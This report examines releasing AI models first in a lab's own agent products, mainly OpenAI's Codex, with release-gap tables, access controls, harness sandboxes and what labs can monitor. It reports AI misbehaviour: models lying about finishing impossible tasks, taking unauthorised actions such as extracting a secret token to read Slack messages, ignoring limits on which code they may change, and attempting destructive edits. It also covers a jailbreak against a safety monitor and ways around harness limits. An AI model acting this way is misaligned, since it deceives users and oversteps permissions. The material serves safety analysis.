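# Releasing AI models first through a lab's own agent products as a way to monitor safety

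## What a first-party release is, and which models have had one

A first-party release is the launch of an AI model in its lab's own products before outside developers can build on it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has launched several models this way since September 2025, most of them for coding. Paying subscribers could use each new model immediately in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Developers who wanted to use the model in their own software had to wait, in one case for a day and in another for nearly four weeks.

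From December 2025 onwards, OpenAI explained the wait as a safety measure. A new model may behave badly, or help people do harm, in ways that testing missed, and the lab can notice and correct this more easily in its own product than in thousands of programs written by others. A less flattering explanation is that the wait keeps customers using the lab's own products while the model is newest. Judging either explanation requires understanding the difference between a model and the software around it.

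### One task, done two ways

A language model takes in text (and often images) and produces text. To open a file, run a test or keep a record of last week's work, it needs a harness, which is software that supplies instructions, tools, memory and permissions. A model in a harness is an agent. When the same lab makes both the model and the harness, as with Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, the result is a first-party agent product. Outside developers can also build their own harness and send requests from it to the model through an API (application programming interface).

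In *GPT-5-Codex*, Willison (2025) described using both routes on a single day. He maintains LLM, a command-line program for querying language models, and wanted to add tool support to its plugin for OpenAI's models. He used GPT-5-Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 tuned for programming, in the terminal version of Codex, and the model wrote most of the code.

Codex handles a job like that in a loop. The developer types a request, and Codex sends it to OpenAI's servers with instructions that OpenAI wrote and a list of tools (read this file, run that command, change these lines). The model often responds with a request to use one of the tools. Codex carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, repeating this until the model returns a finished answer. The instructions can be very specific. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for a later model, includes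 a close imitation of one passage, which the company had used in a benchmark run. It forbids new test files unless the project's conventions require one or no existing file is suitable.

OpenAI builds limits into the harness as well. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (a system card is a lab's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards) separates the safeguards trained into GPT-5-Codex from those built into the product. The training covers harmful tasks and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model will read. The product adds a sandbox, which limits what the agent's commands can touch, and a setting for the agent's network access. Developers who call the model through the API get the training but have to build their own sandbox.

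Once the API opened, Willison could call the same model from his own program, LLM. In a small demonstration, he gave the model one tool, a function that reports the installed version of LLM, and asked what the version was. It answered 0.27.1. Willison's program was now running the same kind of loop that Codex runs. To have the model rewrite his plugin this way, he would have needed tools for reading and editing files, and he would have had to decide for himself whether the agent could delete things or go online without permission. He would also have paid for each token, or fragment of text, at $1.25 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, with a 90 per cent discount on input that the servers had recently processed. The discount matters for agents because each pass through the loop resends the conversation so far.

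Many programmers use Cursor or GitHub Copilot instead of Codex or a program of their own. In these products, one company supplies the harness and another the model. They also depend on the API, so a first-party stage excludes them. GitHub (2025) offered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Copilot on 4 December 2025, the day that model's API opened. When GPT-5.2-Codex reached the API in January, Neowin's *OpenAI's most advanced coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, is now available via API* (2026) listed Cursor, Windsurf, Factory and GitHub among the tools that already supported it.

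The line between a lab's own products and its API has been less clear since 10 September 2026, when OpenAI opened an "Agents API" in public beta that gives outside developers paid use of the Codex harness itself. According to OpenAI's API *Changelog* (2026), OpenAI runs the session, while developers connect their own tools and, if they like, their own sandbox. A developer can therefore use the lab's harness and the API at once. The term "first-party stage" should therefore mean only the period in which a new model is available in the lab's own products and not through its API at all.

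### Staged release before Codex

The idea of releasing a model in steps predates agents. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator, over nine months, with smaller versions before the largest, and called the process staged release. OpenAI was giving away the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and couldn't take them back once people had downloaded them. It therefore made sense to release weaker versions first and leave time between releases to notice misuse and reconsider whether to release the strongest.

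Most frontier models since then have stayed on their makers' servers. A lab that hosts its model can cut off access again, which makes staged release easier and has also made the term vaguer. It now means giving access in steps, so that lessons from one step can change or stop the next. A lab can still begin with a weaker version, or with fewer users, either vetted organisations or a group of strangers small enough to watch closely. It can also admit everyone but limit what they can do, by withholding fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data), capping the rate of requests, or keeping people inside an interface the lab manages.

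A first-party stage limits how people can use a model. Anyone with the right subscription can use it, but only through the lab's harness. Withholding the API is a blunt way to enforce this, but more precise restrictions are hard to design. Once people can call a model from their own code, they can choose their own harness, and a lab would struggle even to define which harnesses are too powerful to allow.

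Most releases may not need a first-party stage. New models are usually only a little better than models that everyone can already use, so holding one back for two weeks prevents little harm at best. If a lab tested thoroughly, left a margin for what its tests missed, resisted jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety training) and monitored for misuse, a first-party stage would catch little more. But labs do all of these things imperfectly. The need for a stage also depends on the model, because even a small improvement stops being harmless when a model is close to being able to help with a catastrophe.

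### Five gaps

Five OpenAI models have had a first-party stage with clear start and end dates and a stated plan for the API: GPT-5-Codex, GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max, GPT‑5.2‑Codex, GPT‑5.3‑Codex and GPT‑5.5. OpenAI launched the first in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) and explained the wait for the API in a forum post, *Upgrades to Codex*. The *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025) gives the launch date of the second. The launch posts for the other three are *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). The API dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

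| Model | In OpenAI's own products | In the API | Gap | Reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 15 September 2025 | 23 September 2025 | 8 days | OpenAI was "working on optimizing GPT-5-Codex for use in other agentic coding tools" |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 4 December 2025 | 15 days | No reason; OpenAI wrote that "API access is coming soon" |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | 14 January 2026 | 27 days | OpenAI was "working towards safely enabling access" |
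| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 24 February 2026 | 19 days | OpenAI was "working to safely enable API access soon" |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 | 1 day | OpenAI wrote that "API deployments require different safeguards" |

The practice is older than the safety argument for it. In September 2025 OpenAI delayed API access to a model because it had tuned the model to its own harness and wanted time to make it work in other people's. Willison, who was waiting for the API, called the model "half-released". OpenAI also gave no safety reason for the fifteen-day wait for API access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A delay before API access is therefore not in itself evidence of a safety purpose. These cases don't discredit the later safety explanation, though, since a company can find a second and better use for something it began for convenience.

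GPT-5.2-Codex, released in December, was the first of these releases that OpenAI described using the word "safely". OpenAI rates its models' dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, where "High" requires safeguards before release and "Critical" is the level above. It rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High for cybersecurity but said it was planning as though each new model might reach that level. It promised API access within weeks and said lessons from the release would inform how it widened access. At the same time, it was piloting an invitation-only programme to give vetted security professionals more permissive models for defensive work.

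GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity, and the first it had trained directly to find software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack from end to end, and called its measures precautionary. One of them was fallback routing, which automatically sends some suspicious requests to an older model, GPT-5.2. In Fortune, Goldman (2026), *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, gave the most specific account of why API access was sensitive, writing that full access would let people automate the model at scale.

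By GPT-5.5, the wait for API access had shrunk to a day. OpenAI said it was working with partners and customers on the safety and security requirements for serving the model at scale. It opened the API the next day and updated the system card to describe the extra safeguards. A lab can't learn much from watching users for one day. If the delay had a purpose, it was probably to finish preparations that were already far along, but it may have been ordinary slack in a product launch. Willison (2025) recorded the same one-day lag for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI announced for ChatGPT in November 2025 and added to the API a day later.

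Some outsiders had already run GPT-5.5 in their own software while ordinary developers were still waiting for the API. Nearly 200 early-access partners had tried the model before its launch, and OpenAI published some of their praise, including a comment from the chief executive of Axiom Bio, a drug-discovery company, about using it "in our harness". When a lab describes a model as available only in its own products, early-access partners may therefore be an exception.

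### Did these models need holding back?

The doubt about small steps applies fairly well to GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2. Plain GPT-5.2 had been in the API since 11 December, a week before the coding version appeared in Codex. OpenAI called the coding version stronger at cybersecurity than any model it had released, but the two scored about the same in the comparison it published in February with the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex. On capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a practice system, GPT-5.2 scored 67.7 per cent and GPT-5.2-Codex 67.4. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, they scored 55.6 and 56.4 per cent. The coding version may have been better at long jobs, which such tests measure poorly. Still, during the 27 days that developers waited for GPT-5.2-Codex in the API, they and anyone with bad intentions could already use a nearly equal model there.

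The first-party stage of GPT-5.3-Codex's release is harder for a sceptic to dismiss, because it kept people from running a clearly stronger hacking model from their own code. The model improved on its predecessor from 67.4 to 77.6 per cent on capture-the-flag exercises, from 64.0 to 77.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at the command line, and from 38.2 to 64.7 on OSWorld-Verified, which tests the operation of a desktop computer. On SWE-Bench Pro it gained less than half a percentage point. OpenAI added no other GPT-5.3 model to the API until March, so developers could not get around the restriction by using a related model there.

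The gaps show no obvious relation to how dangerous the models are. The longest was for a model below the High threshold. The gap was nineteen days for a model at High and one day for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI treated as High for both cybersecurity and biology. If the stage were mainly a period of observation, one would generally expect longer gaps for more dangerous models. The dates make more sense if the stage is mainly time for building safeguards, because a lab can reuse safeguards in later releases. OpenAI says that it introduced its cyber safeguards with GPT-5.2 and kept refining them in later releases. This explanation is inferred from five dates, though, and factors such as computing capacity, a rival's launch or a holiday in late December could move a date by a week or two.

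OpenAI released its most recent flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported that both reached ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API at the same time, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also presents them as available in all three. For some earlier models, such as GPT-6 Sol (22 September) and GPT-6.1 Sol (29 September), the changelog gives only the API release date, so it doesn't show whether Codex users had them sooner.

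All five models in the table are OpenAI's, so they are evidence of one company's practice over eight months and a weak basis for generalising about the industry.

### Restricting the users instead

Labs instead released several of the most capable models of 2026 in stages that began with organisations they chose. In April, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to security researchers under the name Project Glasswing, a restriction Willison thought necessary. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the request of the US government, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The model family became available through the API on 9 July.

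GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, is the best-documented example. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing. OpenAI then released Astra first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. ChatGPT subscribers and API developers were to get access at the same time, "in the coming days".

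OpenAI's changelog nonetheless lists Astra's API release under 3 September, the day of the launch. Willison (2026) wrote that day that he did not have access yet, and he gave the API name the model would have once it rolled out. A changelog entry can therefore mark the start of a rollout rather than the day every developer could call the model. The same could be true of dates in the table, although Willison's own API call confirms the date for GPT-5-Codex.

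Astra's initial release was nearly the reverse of GPT-5.3-Codex's. In February, anyone with a paid ChatGPT plan could use GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex, but software companies with their own agents had to wait for the API. In September, OpenAI restricted who could use Astra but did not confine those users to its own products. Ordinary ChatGPT subscribers had to wait, while Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told OpenAI that it was integrating Astra into Devin's own harness on launch day.

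A lab can also limit both where a model is available and who can use it. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI gave the general public access only through its own products, and loosened restrictions on security work for vetted users through its trusted access programme. A lab can keep a limit on users in place indefinitely. Since August 2026, OpenAI has offered GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model it trained for penetration testing and similar work, through the API to defenders it has separately approved, and it has not promised to open access to everyone else.

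Vetting users deals most directly with bad intentions. If a lab knows who its users are and has reason to trust them, their choice of software matters less. A first-party stage does little vetting, since a subscription is enough to get in. Any benefit of the product restriction therefore has to come from the harness, though some GPT-5.5 users could reach the model from other software with their Codex credentials.

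OpenAI has published one measurement of how much a harness can reduce misbehaviour. Codex includes Auto-review, a check that approves or denies actions the agent proposes to take. OpenAI tested it on computer-use tasks chosen because they tempt models to misbehave. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the GPT-5.6 family, misbehaved in 22.0 per cent of cases without Auto-review and in 4.3 per cent with it. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 2.4 and 1.8 per cent. Auto-review therefore cut misbehaviour by about four-fifths in the older model and by a quarter in the newer one. OpenAI produced these figures on its own benchmark, and they cover only agents that misbehave on their own. They don't measure how well Auto-review works against a user who is trying to cause damage.

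Some of these protections now also work outside Codex. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI extended automatic review to eligible projects in the Agents API. With Astra it also began misalignment monitoring on all outside use that involves tools, including use through the API. This monitoring automatically checks a model's reasoning and actions for behaviour its user did not authorise. The safety case for withholding a model from the API weakens as a lab adds more of its harness's protections there. A lab that has already decided whom to serve still has to show what it gains by making those people use its own harness first.

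## Choosing the purpose of the stage and checking that the restriction holds

A lab should decide which harm it wants to reduce before it chooses the limits of a first-party stage, in which people can use the model only through the lab's own harness. Someone may deliberately use the model to do damage, or automate that misuse so that it happens thousands of times. The agent may do things its user never authorised, or the model may have faults. A first-party stage helps a good deal with some of these problems and hardly at all with others.

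### What one harness changes

Confining a model to the lab's own products does little to keep out a determined attacker, who can buy a subscription. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), people had to log in to use that model's advanced cyber capabilities, but anyone who logged in had them by default, subject to monitoring. A harness doesn't make users' intentions clearer either, since a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from its maintainer or from someone planning to break in.

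Some attacks also work through any text box. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, spent about ten hours attacking GPT-5.3-Codex with an automated safety monitor switched on. It built a single-message jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. In principle, a subscriber could type such a message into Codex. But the jailbreak was unreliable, and reached a success rate of about 78 per cent on the test requests only when the institute could try each one up to 200 times. An attacker who retries that often from one account gives the lab many chances to notice, so the volume of requests matters as well as their content.

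OpenAI rates a model High for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, so volume is central to its definition of danger. Withholding the API takes away the most convenient way to send thousands of requests from a program, but Codex can also run unattended for long periods. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex in the command-line version of Codex with approvals and the sandbox turned off. It allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge and restarted the agent when it gave up.

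In a case like that, limits on each account restrict volume. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*, reported that ChatGPT, Work and Codex would draw on one allowance, measured in tokens, from December. Subscribers can exceed that allowance by buying credits from OpenAI, and an attacker can also open several accounts or rent someone else's. However, IT之家's *OpenAI 回应 Codex 使用限制* (2026) reported that reselling or sharing Codex subscriptions through a tool called sub2api would trigger OpenAI's risk controls.

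The harness matters most when the danger comes from the agent's own actions. In the cloud version of Codex, the agent works in an isolated container with no network access unless the user turns it on. On a user's own computer, the default settings block network access and limit file edits to the current project. These limits apply whether the model has misunderstood an instruction or is following one that an attacker planted.

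OpenAI addressed one fault in both the model and the harness. Its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during a task. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. It also added instructions to the command-line version of Codex so that the model would check with the user about conflicting edits before continuing. A developer using a different harness would benefit from the training but not from those instructions.

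However, users can loosen the limits. OpenAI launched Codex's cloud version without network access, then, at users' request, let them turn it on for individual projects. Someone else's product can also run the lab's harness with its checks off. OpenClaw, a popular third-party agent, runs OpenAI's models by default through the Codex runtime, which works with or without approval steps.

A sandbox also can't stop bad behaviour that stays within the agent's permissions. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed parts of its staff's coding sessions with the new model. GPT-5.5 was somewhat more likely than GPT-5.4 to treat existing work as its own, ignore limits on which code it could change, or start acting when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this behaviour was low severity. Keeping the model inside Codex would not make it less likely to lie about finishing a task.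 In a separate test by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, GPT-5.5 lied about having completed an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4.

Ordinary faults are easier to diagnose in one harness, because the lab knows roughly what instructions and tools the model had. But the lab learns mostly about how the model behaves in that harness. An OpenAI employee whom Willison quoted said that Codex models train with the harness present, so they may work well in Codex and badly elsewhere. A longer stage won't reveal faults that appear only in other people's tools. The lab would probably learn more about those from a handful of outside companies with their own harnesses than from another week of Codex use.

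### Six controls that often come together

"Available only in our own products" can describe several controls at once, which are worth separating because a lab can remove one and keep the rest.

| Control | What it limits | Example at OpenAI | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | The app or interface through which people reach a model | A new model in ChatGPT and Codex but not in the API | A subscriber with bad intentions |
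| Account | Use by people the lab can't warn, limit or ban | Login for GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cyber capabilities | A banned user with a new account |
| Identity check | Who can have a capability | Verification for people who often do high-risk security work | A vetted person who misuses it |
| Permitted use | What the rules allow | A ban on reselling trusted access | Rule-breaking that nobody notices |
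| Rate limit | How much one account can do | A shared token allowance | Extra accounts, or bought credits |
| Network address | Where requests can come from | An address list for GPT-6 Cyber in the API | An intruder inside an approved network |

The identity check is the closest match for deliberate misuse, and the account and the rate limit are the closest for automated misuse. None of the six directly limits what an agent can do on a user's computer. Restricting the surface does so only if every remaining route goes through the lab's harness with its protections on.

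Surface and harness are easy to confuse. The employee whom Willison quoted described Codex as a model, a harness and a set of surfaces, which are the ways people interact with the agent. One harness can therefore serve a terminal, a code editor and a web page. The account is separate from both, and two people running the same software may be under different restrictions depending on how they sign in. OpenAI's *Authentication* explains that people can sign in to the command-line version of Codex with either a ChatGPT account or an API key, and that this choice determines which administrative controls and data rules apply.

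### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI has put most of its effort against deliberate misuse into restricting who gets access. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the day GPT-5.3-Codex came out, describes the company's access programme as an "identity and trust-based framework". The programme is based on the premise that defenders and attackers make many of the same requests, so a model that refuses everything suspicious hinders legitimate work.

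In the first version, OpenAI distinguished plainly harmful help, such as stealing credentials, from "high-risk dual-use" help, such as complex exploitation techniques or large-scale scanning, which defenders also need. A logged-in user could do some high-risk work without verifying their identity, but those who did it often had to verify to keep the advanced capabilities. Even verified users could lose access if they kept seeking harmful help. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI became stricter and allowed only people in the programme to use agents for large-scale vulnerability research or to chain exploits.

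Trusted access to GPT-5.5 started in Codex. By June 2026, OpenAI was telling approved users that they could also run the model in their internal security tools and in the automated pipelines that build and test their software, if the work stayed within the approved scope. OpenAI restricted which people and organisations had access but largely let them choose the harness.

OpenAI now runs the programme as Daybreak, with two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red gives access to models OpenAI built for cybersecurity, for more aggressive authorised work, including penetration testing. Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to OpenAI, they need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is signing in. Existing members had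 until 1 October 2026 to meet these requirements, which mean that a stolen password is no longer enough to take over an account and probably make accounts harder to rent out.

After OpenAI approves a customer, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular users or API projects, and in the Codex app the user then has to switch it on. OpenAI forbids approved customers from reselling the access or building it into products for their own customers. It also says that a purchase does not guarantee approval.

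These measures mostly address who is asking, not what the agent then does. An honest penetration tester could pass every identity check and still have an agent that attacks the wrong company's server. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, its guidance for API customers, warns that trusted access "doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope". It advises developers to check each sensitive action before the agent takes it, and to block the action if the check isn't working. OpenAI also concedes that vetting will sometimes let in a bad actor.

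### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model, as Critical and adds restrictions on the API customer's own setup. An organisation needs Daybreak Red and then separate approval for this model. To call it through the API, the organisation must also configure a project (a division of its API account with its own keys and settings) and an IP allowlist (the network addresses that may send requests).

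OpenAI's *IP allowlist* explains that OpenAI rejects requests from any address not on the list, even when they carry a valid API key. This mainly protects against key theft, since someone who copies a key can't use it from home. It doesn't stop a malicious employee on the approved network or an attacker who has already broken into that network. It also doesn't cover people signing in to OpenAI's website. ChatGPT has a separate, optional control for enterprise and educational workspaces, described in OpenAI's *IP allowlisting for ChatGPT*.

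An approved organisation can use GPT-6 Cyber either in Codex or through the API. So for a model at the top of its danger scale, OpenAI relied on selecting customers and securing their access, and did not require its own harness. This counts against the view that a first-party harness is essential when the risks are high. The best argument for the harness is that vetting works only for small numbers of customers. A lab can investigate a few hundred security teams but not every ChatGPT subscriber, so in a mass release the harness may be the only one of these protections it can offer everyone, provided that subscribers actually use it.

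### GPT-5.5 as a test

On 23 April 2026, the day before GPT-5.5 reached the API, users could already run it outside the lab's own agent products. Willison (2026), in *A pelican for GPT-5.5 via the semi-official Codex backdoor API*, described running the model from his program LLM on a Codex subscription. He also had preview access to GPT-5.5, but he used the subscription to make his test drawings of a pelican riding a bicycle.

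OpenAI staff had already encouraged this kind of use, so it would be hard to describe what Willison did as breaking in. On 30 March Romain Huet of OpenAI wrote that the company wanted people to use Codex and their ChatGPT subscriptions "wherever they like", and named several outside tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and had recently joined OpenAI, told another developer that using a subscription this way was officially supported. Willison presumably called the route "semi-official" because these statements were social media posts, not contract terms.

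Willison needed an OpenAI account and a paid plan, and his requests counted as use of that subscription. He did not need Codex's harness, which includes the sandbox and approval steps and is the part of the product that does most to contain an agent's unauthorised actions. The model's training still applied, and presumably so did any checks that OpenAI ran on its own servers. The restriction kept GPT-5.5 behind paid accounts, but on its first day it failed to keep the model inside a known harness.

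Withholding the API did still exclude companies that wanted to offer GPT-5.5 to their own customers, since they generally could not do so with one person's subscription. Much of the system card's discussion of API safeguards against cyber misuse concerns such companies, whose traffic may come from thousands of people OpenAI has never dealt with. On this reading, OpenAI's explanation that the API needed "different safeguards" makes sense, but the restriction applied to serving the model to others, not to using it outside Codex.

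Someone defending the stage could answer that the important thing is that everyone is logged in, because OpenAI can then watch an account more closely, block more of its requests, ask its owner to apply for trusted access, or ban it. These measures help against misuse, especially at scale, because an attacker who keeps losing accounts has to keep replacing them. But OpenAI acknowledges that enforcement by account is coarse and that banned users may return under new identities. The measures also do little about unauthorised actions by an agent. If an agent deletes a user's files, for example, banning the user doesn't restore them.

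The answer also doesn't explain why an individual developer should have to wait. API customers have accounts too, and OpenAI can limit or ban them. If accounts and allowances make it safe enough to serve a subscriber through outside software, they should also make it safe enough to serve an individual developer with an API key and the same allowance. The argument supports a cap on each account, and perhaps a delay for companies that resell access.

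OpenAI has since made outside use of subscriptions more official. In May 2026, the code editor company Zed (2026) announced that its agent could run OpenAI's models on a ChatGPT subscription, and said it had worked with OpenAI on the arrangement. In *Codex for Open Source*, OpenAI tells programmers to use whichever coding tools they prefer and names OpenClaw among them. A newer scheme, described in OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT*, lets some partner apps ask customers for permission to use their plan's allowance, and customers can refuse or set a limit.

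That newer scheme could give OpenAI back some control over harnesses. It launched with a limited set of partners, and a lab that knows which apps are connecting could, for example, withhold a new model from them for two weeks. A lab can also close the route entirely, as Anthropic did to OpenClaw that April. The Next Web attributed that decision to cost. OpenAI therefore chose to leave the gap in GPT-5.5's first-party stage, and a lab that wants to keep a new model inside its own harness can choose to close it.

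### Questions for a reviewer

A launch post is weak evidence that a restriction exists. These questions should give a reviewer better evidence, and several need to be answered with a test rather than a statement from the lab.

- **Which harm is the stage meant to reduce, and which control does the work?** "Safety" is not a sufficient answer. If the lab names unauthorised actions but can point only to logins and rate limits, the control doesn't match the harm.
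- **Can an ordinary subscriber use the new model from software the lab didn't write?** The reviewer should ask the lab for a list of supported outside tools and try one on launch day, with a normal account and the lab's permission. Public statements by staff count as evidence here, particularly if they are more permissive than the launch post.
- **Which protections remain when someone uses another harness?** The lab should be able to say which run on its servers and which exist only in its app. It should also say what share of use in its own app has the sandbox or approvals turned off.
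- **How much can one person do in a day?** The answer should include bought credits, additional accounts and shared accounts, as well as the standard allowance.
- **Who is exempt?** Early-access partners may already have the model in their own harnesses. Cloud platforms are another route to check, since OpenAI offers some Daybreak models through Amazon Bedrock.
- **What happens to a banned user who comes back?** A reviewer can ask how many returning users the lab has caught and how it found them. A lab that has never looked won't have a number.
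- **Does the network restriction reject a valid key from the wrong address?** For OpenAI's API, the request should fail with an error saying that the address is not authorised. The test has to cover the specific project that uses the model, because a project's own list replaces the organisation's list and may be looser.

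## What the lab can monitor in its own product and through the API

One argument for releasing a model first in a lab's own products is that the lab can monitor agents more closely there than through the API. This was clearly true at the start of 2026. By autumn, OpenAI was monitoring agents both in its own products and through the API, and much of what it could still see only in its products was how users behaved.

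### One session, two routes

Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested it on simulated Codex tasks. In one, a user asked the agent to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra looked in a running service's settings, found a secret token, and used it to read Slack messages as though it were the service. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the user had not explicitly allowed the agent to extract the token.

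Suppose the same thing happened to two real customers, one working in Codex and the other using an outside company's agent that calls Astra through the API. In both cases the model runs on OpenAI's servers, which receive the user's request and produce the model's reasoning and the command to open the settings. The harness runs the command and sends back the result, including the secret token, because the model needs the result to choose the next step. OpenAI could therefore record the main evidence of misbehaviour on both routes.

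OpenAI can record more of what the user does in Codex than in the outside agent. Codex may prompt the user to approve a command, and OpenAI can record the answer because it wrote that software. It can also record that the user pressed stop when the Slack messages appeared. In the outside agent, the other company's software handles approvals and interruptions, if it offers them. If the user interrupted that agent, OpenAI might notice only that the API requests had stopped.

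The table lists what a lab can record. What it keeps depends on its contracts and on customers' data settings.

| Signal | In the lab's own product | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes | Yes, though a program may have written them |
| Reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Tool calls | Yes | Yes |
| Tool results | Yes, from a harness the lab wrote | Whatever the customer's harness reports |
| User approvals | Yes, unless the user has turned approvals off | Only if they appear in the conversation |
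| Interruptions | Yes | Usually not |
| Identity | The subscriber's account | The customer's account, and its users only if the customer labels them |
| Links between requests | Yes | Only with certain settings |

Many harnesses resend the conversation with each API request, so a request late in a session can contain most of that session. The lab can't follow the whole session this way when an agent starts a new conversation, hands work to a second agent, or replaces its history with a summary to save space. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can leave out details, such as why a fix failed.

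### What Anthropic could not reconstruct

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from both the API and Claude Code to study how people supervise agents. The researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from thousands of API customers, along with whole sessions from Claude Code, 500,000 of them in one analysis. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the conversations, so they had Claude classify the data. Claude rated each API tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, taking into account the developer's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point.

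In the Claude Code data, new users let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic interprets this to mean that, with experience, people stop approving each step in advance and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong.

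The researchers could also time each of the agent's turns, from when Claude started working to when it stopped. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

On the API, about 80 per cent of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions looked irreversible. Human involvement seemed to fall as the work became harder, from 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on complex ones. The figures for human involvement are upper limits, because Claude sometimes classified calls as involving a person when nobody was involved.

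Anthropic had no reliable way to join separate API requests into sessions, so it could not measure how long an API agent worked on its own or how its users' habits changed. It also could not tell whether somebody later checked the work in the customer's own system, or whether a financial trade that Claude ordered took place. In one of the riskiest groups of API calls, agents planted back doors, disguised as ordinary features, to steal keys. Anthropic expected that many of the riskiest calls came from security tests, but it could not confirm this from the traffic. A lab that cannot tell tests from attacks may ignore a real attack or cut off people testing their own defences.

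The API data was more varied. Claude Code users overwhelmingly write software, but software accounted for only about half of the API calls. Anthropic also found API agents retrieving medical records, trading cryptocurrency and, in one group, moving containers of metallic sodium in laboratories. A lab that launches a model only in a coding product would probably learn little about how the model behaves in such jobs, even with complete session records.

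The study was also poorly suited to finding a lone attacker, because Anthropic excluded groups of actions that too few customers performed from the API analysis. This protects privacy but also removes the rare cases a security team would most want to see.

Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. It could count the people as well as the sessions because it runs the product. An API provider can do the same only if its customers tell it which of their users sent each request.

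### Checking API traffic for misuse

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 through the API on 24 April 2026, it updated the system card with more detail on its API safeguards. OpenAI says it asks customers with many users to attach a safety identifier, a label that stands for one end user, to their requests. OpenAI can then act against that user without penalizing the customer's other users.

OpenAI was also making arrangements with customers that did a lot of security work or served programmers. In some cases, it would preserve content that its classifiers had flagged as a severe cyber risk so its staff could investigate. In others, it would exchange threat information with the customer. It kept its existing approach for most customers, who did little security work.

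These measures depend more on customers' cooperation than on new monitoring technology. OpenAI already knew which subscriber had sent a request in its own products, but for API requests it had to get that information from the company whose application sent the request.

OpenAI's current rules for API models rated High or Critical for cybersecurity give customers a strong reason to send safety identifiers for their users. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI can temporarily withdraw access to the model, and requests then fail with the error code `cyber_policy`. For example, a company's coding assistant might have 10,000 users, one of whom is writing malware. OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation if the company sends no safety identifiers, but if it does send them, OpenAI may suspend only that user, after human review and warnings. The restriction lasts seven days, though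 a customer that thinks it is a mistake can ask OpenAI to lift it sooner.

OpenAI still has to trust the company to give each person one consistent label. If the company itself is the attacker, it could invent a new user for every request, although all the requests would still come from its account.

Some checks act on content as the model produces it. For Astra, OpenAI scans every conversation with a fast classifier that looks for biological and cybersecurity topics. A slower reasoning model examines whatever the classifier flags and blocks high-risk answers. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI also looks for warning signs in the model's internal activity, and can hold back text while another check tests whether it is harmful. None of these checks requires the lab's own harness, although OpenAI says its API safeguards differ from those in Codex.

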